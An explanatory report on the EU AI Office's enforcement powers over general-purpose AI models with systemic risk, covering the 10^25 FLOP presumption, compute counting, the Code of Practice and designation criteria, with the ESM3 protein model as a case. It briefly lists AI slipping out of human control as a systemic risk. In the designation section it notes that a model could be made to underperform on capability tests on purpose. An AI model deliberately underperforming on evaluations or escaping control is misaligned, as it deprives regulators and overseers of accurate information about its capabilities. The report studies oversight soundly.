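# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and whether they work as early warning

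## What is the AI Office, and what would it have to do to give early warning?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The duties on those systems grow with the risk of the use. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for members of the European Parliament, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires only disclosure for others and leaves the rest mostly alone.

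A separate part of the Act, Chapter V, covers the large models on which companies build such products. Its rules are strictest for the few models powerful enough to cause harm across the whole EU. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from their developers, test the models, require safeguards or withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. These powers don't guarantee early warning, because a regulator can punish companies thoroughly and still learn of each disaster only after it happens.

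### A part of the Commission

Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Office is a "function" of the Commission, and every mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office has no legal existence of its own, unlike EU agencies such as the European Medicines Agency. A formal demand for a developer's file therefore comes from the Commission, as would a decision to pull a model from the market.

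The Commission has other interests in AI besides safety. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes innovation and adoption in his brief, alongside testing and evaluation. The Office could still give a frank warning, but any warning would come from a body that also wants Europeans to use more AI.

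Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V of the Act, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on its own territory. If it needs something from the developer of a general-purpose model, it may ask the Commission to use its powers, but it can't use them itself. Lawmakers gave the Commission these exclusive powers to make the best use of expertise at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page.

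There is a good case for having a single supervisor. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and some have drawn criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. A single supervisor avoids that, but if the AI Office overlooks a dangerous model, no national authority has the power under the Act to investigate it instead. A warning from the AI Office also might not reach the right officials in every member state. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered eight of the 27 member states.

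### Which models, and what their makers must do

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which matters a good deal for early warning. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free, regardless of the provider's home country. Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business.

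Systemic risk is harder to define because the Act ties it to the state of the art. It is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's August 2026 statement gave as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, AI that slips out of human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Because the definition includes foreseeable harm, it does not prevent action before anyone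 is hurt.

A general-purpose AI model has systemic risk (making it a "systemic-risk model") if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as such. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, though free and open-source models are exempt from these last two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, record and report serious incidents,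 and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Evaluation and risk assessment can reveal a danger before it causes harm, but incident reports mostly can't, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm.

### The dates

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph writes that in the year between, the Office could engage informally with companies but could not compel them.

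*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office received information from providers and pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and plans to continue them, using its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. This approach may help with early warning, because an engineer might mention a worrying test result in a regular call months before a lawyer would put it in a formal reply. But dialogue relies more on the company's goodwill than a formal request does, since a formal request carries the threat of a fine for a false or missing answer.

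According to the law firm WSGR, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until a third date, 2 August 2027, to comply. A model that first reached the EU market in 2026 doesn't get this extra time, so the gap concerns older models. Those are less likely to cause surprises, though people keep finding new uses for them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers began. The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is best known for delaying the main duties for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

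For the AI Office it mostly meant more work. The Office is now the only supervisor for AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A developer's own chatbot, running on its own model, is a clear example. The Office is also the only supervisor for AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act. Exceptions include systems that law enforcement authorities provide. The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Under the regulation, officials may, among other things, enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data.

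The Omnibus left the rules on the models themselves almost unchanged. It did not alter the classification of systemic-risk models, their providers' duties, or the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, require measures and fine providers. The Office may inspect a company's premises over its chatbot, but its powers over the model inside the chatbot do not include such inspections. This gap may be smaller in practice, because the Office is allowed to use what it collects in an inspection for the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the model rules. No court has ruled on how far that permission extends. The right to enter premises also applies only within the EU, and many of the leading developers do their work in the United States or China.

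The Omnibus also requires that the Office get "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but it gives no figure. Christoph, writing while the text was still being negotiated, expected the added tasks to worsen an existing staff shortage.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 obliges a provider to assess systemic risks but gives little idea of how or how often to do so, or in what form to report to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of that. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter bears on early warning, and it applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

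Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties behind it whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page explains that a signatory can show it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission and a board of member-state representatives have judged adequate. A provider of a systemic-risk model that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Following a European harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law takes a company to comply within the scope of that standard. Following the Code does not, so the Commission could still find that a signatory that followed it had broken the Act. The Omnibus restated that the Code creates no such presumption when it removed the Commission's power to give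 such a code general validity by a formal act.

In practice, companies that sign the Code get lighter supervision. In guidelines quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it means the Office will look hardest at what the Code covers when it supervises signatories. It could therefore take longer to notice a danger that was not foreseen when the Code was written.

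Most of the leading Western developers have signed all three chapters. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The Commission's current list has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters here. Meta did not sign any of them. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed reported that the first list had no Chinese companies, and the current one still lacks DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The Office therefore depends most on its formal powers when dealing with the developers it probably knows least well.

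### What early warning takes

Early warning of a dangerous model takes four things:

1. A signal arrives before the harm.
2. Someone has a duty to assess it.
3. A message goes to those who can act.
4. They still have time to act when it reaches them.

Suppose that in March a company's testers find that its new model can break into the control software of power stations, and that in June criminals start using it to do so. The test result is an early signal, but it leads to nothing if it is in a document that no official has to read. If an official reads it but discusses it only with the company, in confidence, the grid operators still don't know about the danger. If they hear about it on the last day of May, they can do very little before the attacks start. Any one of these failures is enough for the warning to fail.

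Who can act on a warning depends on the danger. Sometimes it is the provider, which can hold back a release, or the Commission, which can restrict the model, and the warning hardly has to go beyond them. But once criminals have their own copy of a model, taking it off the EU market won't stop them. The warning then has to reach the people who run the power stations, in every member state and outside the EU.

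It is reasonable to hold the AI Office to this standard, even though it is a market regulator, the AI Act is in large part product law, and the Office could fail the test without breaking any rule. The risks include biological attacks and loss of control, and a fine cannot make up for either. Ordinary enforcement also starts only after an infringement, but a model can be dangerous even when its provider has complied with the law. Christoph asks whether the Office will send information requests routinely or wait until something has gone wrong. Only routine requests have much chance of revealing a danger early.

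A duty to warn would require the Commission to pass what it learns to a named recipient without delay, which is different from a power to obtain information. The Commission may demand a provider's documents, but it doesn't have to. Even when a provider must report without being asked, that requirement only gets the information to the Commission.

The Omnibus does create a duty like that for high-risk AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. Their providers must report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Even this warning would come only after an incident, and the main rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The Omnibus added no such duty for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk.

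## How does the 10^25 FLOP presumption work, and how good a signal is it?

The Commission is supposed to first learn of a powerful new model while it is being trained. The AI Act therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission if its model passes a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The number of operations doesn't measure danger directly, but a company can calculate it before the model exists, when there is nothing yet to test.

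### What the law presumes and what a provider can dispute

Article 51(1)(a), as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

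Article 52(1), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and can also fine the provider.

Officials will base their enforcement of these articles on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. In the Commission's view, a provider currently has to notify only if it reaches the compute threshold or heavily retrains someone else's systemic-risk model. A model that took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train but matched the best in the world would have high-impact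 capabilities, so it would be a systemic-risk model and its provider would have to meet the duties of Article 55. But the provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it. Elsewhere the Commission describes the duty more broadly, as one to notify when a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and a court might prefer that version.

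Article 52(2) lets a provider whose model exceeds the threshold submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model is an exception to the presumption. The provider bears the burden of proof. It can try to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The European Commission strongly advises the provider to include details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

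The provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. If a model could help someone make a weapon but has been trained to refuse, the Commission would still class it as a systemic-risk model and would treat the refusals as part of how the provider manages the risk. That seems right, because people regularly find ways around refusals.

If the provider's arguments against classification aren't good enough, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them. The provider first gets a draft of the decision and a chance to respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the provider's duties continue in the meantime, so it gains little by arguing just to cause delay. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model stops being classified as having systemic risk when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts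 change substantially.

These arguments may get easier to win because the Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, a new model only slightly over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, so its provider has a better case for an exemption.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission asks companies to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. Most of it usually comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning and other later training, known as post-training, also count. So does the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless that data is publicly accessible. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the computation used to generate all 100. By the same logic,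 the total should include reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well each one scored.

When counting training compute, providers can leave out tests of the model, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that produced only knowledge for the staff. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

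A provider can estimate the total from the design of the model or from the hardware. For many language models the first method comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains where the six comes from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the parameters in use.

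For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual number format, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that speed. At 40%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s does about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

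Larger clusters reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold much faster. The table uses the same speed and 40% utilization throughout, and its example clusters come from Erben and colleagues.

| Chips | Example of a cluster this size | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | DeepSeek-V3 | 141 |
| 10,000 | The example above | 29 |
| 16,384 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 18 |
| 100,000 | xAI's Memphis site, July 2024 | 3 |

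Neither method is exact. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But when Erben and colleagues compared the design and hardware methods on models with enough published detail, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both figures. The Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

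This leaves considerable room for error or manipulation near the threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted margin, and a less scrupulous provider could choose whichever method gave the lower estimate. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, no choice of method would bring the estimate below the threshold.

### When another company does the extra training

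Companies often train an existing model further, and the European Commission doesn't want all of them to take on a provider's duties. It treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the company changes the model significantly. Its rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger.

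If another company further trains a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission presumes that the result is also a systemic-risk model, and that company must notify the Commission. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule can treat equally capable models differently depending on who does the training. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the 10^25 threshold if its own developer adds 2 × 10^24. If another company downloads the model and does the same training, it stays below the one-third threshold, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, so under that test nobody has to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues would have closed this gap by counting both companies' training together.

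A modification can fall below the one-third threshold and still matter. Post-training took about 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which is a quarter of the compute used before that stage. Erben and colleagues note that the gain in reasoning was out of proportion to the compute used. A company that modified someone else's model on that scale would stay below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but it would first have to hear about it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly a provision for the future.

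### How early a notification can arrive

The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts. They have to plan a run of this size and reserve the chips in advance, so they have a good idea of how much compute they will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. If it is below, the provider must track its actual use during training and for the rest of the model's life.

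Three to twelve months before training, a company is planning its infrastructure and can only guess at the total compute it will use. Two to six weeks before, it is running small experiments that make the estimate more reliable. Erben and colleagues would say the company "knows" once it fixes its plan and commits the chips, before it spends most of the money. Their figures for when that happens are inconsistent, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training.

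Suppose a company commits its chips a week before training starts and then takes the full two weeks to notify the AI Office. The Office hears about the model one week into training. With 10,000 chips, that is about three weeks before the model crosses 10^25 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it is four days after. The largest training runs usually last two to four months, which would leave the Office at least seven weeks before pre-training ended, and post-training and testing come after that. That is enough time to ask questions and prepare an evaluation, although whether the provider's other duties apply during training is a separate question.

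The notice can come much later when a small amount of extra training takes a model over the threshold. If the developer of the 9 × 10^24 model has already released it and then decides to add the further 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the extra training takes less than six days on 10,000 chips. The developer must notify "without delay", but the two-week outer limit expires more than a week after training ends. By then the improved model could already be in use.

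A notification also contains very little information. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. Its list doesn't include when training will end, when the model will be released or what the provider expects it to be able to do. Erben and colleagues recommended asking for the expected timeline and for details of the chips and the training plan. They also proposed further submissions after training and when the model was final.

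The AI Office may learn more at this stage from a provider that disputes the classification, because only that provider has to send evidence about capabilities. The other providers tell it that a large model is on the way, but the Office has to ask for more information or wait for later documents to find out whether the model is dangerous.

When the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected providers already training or planning a systemic-risk model to notify it within two weeks.

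### How many models are over the line

The 10^25 FLOP threshold was originally meant to pick out a small group of companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

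More recent counts are higher, but they are also shaky. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, counted more than 30 models over the line in May 2026. In April the same site had reported 12 "notable" models from Epoch AI's database. The word "notable" may explain the gap, since the count depends on which models the database's editors include. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens more models would probably cross the line in the following months.

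Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Their more aggressive projections put hundreds of models above the threshold by 2026, which they warned could be more than a regulator could assess.

The AI Office has to supervise the risk assessments, incident reports and security of every model notified, which takes more work than reading the notification. If a few dozen models are notified and most are much less capable than the best, the staff could easily miss the one that poses the most serious risk.

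### What compute reveals about danger

The case for counting compute starts with its strong link to capability. Across 231 language models that Epoch AI studied, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text, the basic skill that pre-training builds. Erben and colleagues add that compute helps predict a model's average score across many tasks. Companies have also put most of their savings from better methods into larger models, so the biggest training runs have continued to produce many of the most capable ones.

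Compute is also harder to dispute than the alternatives. A benchmark score depends on how the tester phrases the questions, and nobody can measure it until the model exists. Counting operations requires no judgement about what a good answer looks like, and an outsider can roughly check the count against the number of chips a company owns or the energy it uses.

Erben and colleagues concede that this check, which compares a provider's own figures with each other, wouldn't expose a careful fraud. Cloud companies hold better records, but around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records. Finding a training run that a company never declared would be harder still.

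The more serious problem is that total compute doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at any single task. For early warning, the AI Office needs to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station. Compute can predict that next year's models will be better in general, but not which of them will first have a dangerous skill like these.

There are also several ways for a model to become more capable without its count going up much.

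Distillation is probably the most troubling case, because the Commission chose not to count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to train a smaller one for 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to generate training data with the larger model counts unless the data is public, but the original 10^26 FLOP doesn't. If the company sells only the smaller model, its customers get a model below the 10^25 threshold. The exclusion is practical when a company distils from someone else's model, since it often can't know how much compute was used to train that model, but it's much harder to see why a company shouldn't count the compute for its own.

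Better methods have the same effect more slowly. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model just under 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one that was just over it in 2023. On a standard test of school mathematics, for example, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on carefully made synthetic data, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. School mathematics isn't dangerous, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across different fields, but a criminal might want a model for just one narrow skill.

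Compute that the original provider uses for reinforcement learning counts toward the cumulative total, so this training is a weaker objection to the threshold than people sometimes suppose. But it changes how much ability each operation adds, and a modest amount can add a lot. A model that finished pre-training at 7 × 10^24 FLOP could gain a great deal from another 2 × 10^24 and still stay below the threshold.

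Computation at run time doesn't count toward the threshold. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Anyone with enough chips can do this with a released model, and because it requires no further training, it triggers no new notification. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the purpose of a threshold for developers, since users decide how long to run a model. That is a fair point about who should bear the duty, but it leaves the AI Office with a figure from before the model's release and no signal when users get better results by using more computation.

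*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) raises a different objection, that a small AI system built deep into critical infrastructure could do systemic damage, while an enormous model that hardly anyone uses might do none. The objection is a good one if the worry is society's dependence on AI. It is weaker for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where a single user can be enough to cause harm and the most capable models are a natural place to look first.

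The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a good signal that a very large model is arriving from an established developer, and it is the earliest such signal in the Act. It is a poor measure of danger, and it is getting worse as companies find more ways to add ability with little extra compute. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act is a stand-in for uncertainty about these models more than a concrete threshold for action. On that reading, crossing 10^25 FLOP is a reason to examine a model, but models below it still warrant attention. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but this helps only if someone notices the model first.

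### Changing the number

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain parts of a law without a new law being passed.

The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute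 threshold among the year's priorities but said the criteria for systemic risk could wait. Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April. The threshold in the official text of the Act was still 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026.

The most detailed advice came from Erben and colleagues, outside experts whose study was published in October 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Centre made clear that the recommendations were theirs alone. They advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year.

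Even 10^26 would soon be out of date on their own figures. They report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace continued, the 10^25 threshold, set in late 2023, would have to be 64 to 125 times higher by late 2026, or roughly 10^27, to stay as far below the largest models.

Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, since a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year may take a tenth of that later. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also catch many older models. They would rather have the Commission use its designation power for dangerous models trained with less compute.

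The choice of threshold depends on its purpose. A high threshold that rises with the largest training runs is enough to anticipate new abilities, because these have tended to appear first in the largest models. Monitoring every model that has a certain dangerous ability requires a threshold that falls as methods improve, which quickly increases the number of models to supervise.

The same number triggers both the notification and the presumption that the heavier duties of Article 55 apply, which makes choosing a threshold harder than it needs to be. Raising it to 10^26 would spare a company with an unremarkable model a lot of work. It would also end the automatic notice for every model between 10^25 and 10^26, although a two-line message about compute takes a provider almost no effort to send. For early warning, it would be better to keep the notification at 10^25 and raise the threshold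 only for the heavier duties. Article 51(3) doesn't clearly allow that, since Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to the same condition that classifies a model as having systemic risk.

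## How can the Commission designate a model that the threshold misses?

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP becomes a systemic-risk model if the Commission individually designates it. Under Article 51(1)(b), as the European Commission reproduces it, the model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act before anyone is harmed, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. Article 52(4) says only that the Commission "may" designate a model and sets no deadline, so it doesn't have to act even after an alert.

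In practice, the provider's extra duties start when the European Commission designates the model. Strictly speaking, Article 55 applies to any model that matches the best models, but the Commission says in its published answers that it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. A provider that skipped its risk assessment could cite that advice if anyone complained.

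### The seven criteria

Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. It doesn't weight them or set a minimum score. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the lawmakers' explanation, refers to an "overall assessment".

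Criteria (a) to (c) measure scale through the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission can estimate the compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training, which helps when a company won't disclose its figures. But a model that the threshold misses will usually look unremarkable on all three criteria, except perhaps in the quality of its data.

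Criterion (d) is the kind of input and output the model handles, such as text or images, together with the state of the art for each kind. The Annex gives biological sequences as an example. This matters because a model that can't hold a conversation can still be far ahead of others at designing proteins.

Criterion (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do. The Commission has to consider how many tasks the model can perform without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. In the Commission's view, autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

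Comparing a model with "the most advanced" ones requires a measure of capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, offers one. Each model takes a set of tests in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The tests are weighted using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The regulator then adds up the weighted scores and compares the total with that of a reference model. The study's worked example used four tests, more than 30 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The study calls for updating the tests and the reference model every six months. GPT-4o, released in 2024, would be far too weak a reference now.

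The method adds little work, since developers usually run such tests anyway. But it finds models that are generally capable, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would not help judge biological abilities. To find a model with one dangerous skill, the Commission would need tests of that skill. A company could also make its model underperform on purpose.

The last two criteria concern reach. Under (f), the Commission considers whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the law sets no threshold. The 10,000-user presumption is much weaker than the compute presumption because it settles only one of the seven criteria and doesn't by itself make a model a systemic-risk model.

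Reach is also hard to measure from outside. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, found that only the companies that provide access to a model have usable figures. Download counts and search traffic measure popularity, and survey respondents often don't know which model they are using. Even a company's own figures can be too low, because one business customer may build a product with thousands of users. Röttger and colleagues proposed monthly reports to the regulator but left open whether the Act allows anyone to require them. They also suggested that reach might count only when it runs to millions of users.

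They also argue that reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. The risks they have in mind are gradual, such as a political bias that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people. A model with 10,000 business customers is already widely known, so this criterion adds little to early warning.

### Must the Commission also prove systemic risk?

Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it: the risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through other companies' products. Otherwise, they say, all of the most advanced models would qualify, even one whose near-perfect safeguards left it with no systemic risk.

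That example isn't very persuasive, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a risk that the model still has. Recital 111 also weakens the argument, because it says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles.

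Article 52(2) gives them a better argument, because it lets a provider show that its model has high-impact capabilities but "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. That would make little sense if the two were the same thing. But the provider bears the burden of proof, so the most natural reading is that high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model until its provider proves that it poses no systemic risk.

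The dispute matters more for designation, where the Commission itself has to show that the model qualifies. If Hacker and colleagues are right, it must prove every part of the definition of systemic risk as well as equivalent capabilities or impact, which gives the provider more grounds to challenge the designation in court. On their reading, the Commission also could not designate an ordinary model just because a great many people use it, although Recital 111 seems to allow this.

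Much also depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If it had to be a type of risk that only the most advanced models pose, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If the most advanced models merely had to have the capability, ordinary text generation would count, and large-scale discrimination might too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a test this broad, but conclude that the law sets an intermediate one, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones.

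On that reading, a risk that is equally high in advanced and older models isn't systemic, however serious it is. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor released something better, even though it is as dangerous as before. Hacker and colleagues would instead have the law define systemic risk first, and then separately set out which models to regulate, based on practical concerns such as the cost to small companies.

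The Commission also depends on the companies for information about where the frontier is. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers' own criteria and internal know-how still partly determine what "frontier" means. To prove that a model is equivalent to the most capable models, the Commission needs a good idea of what those models can do, and some of that evidence is available only inside the companies.

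### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, part of its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can compare thousands of variants on a computer much faster than in a laboratory. This helps them develop vaccines, but it might also help someone make a pathogen that evades vaccines.

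*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. This assessment rests on the researchers' own judgement, not measurements, and leaves aside most of the practical difficulty of getting materials and a laboratory. Researchers also disagree about how much such tools help. Peppin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

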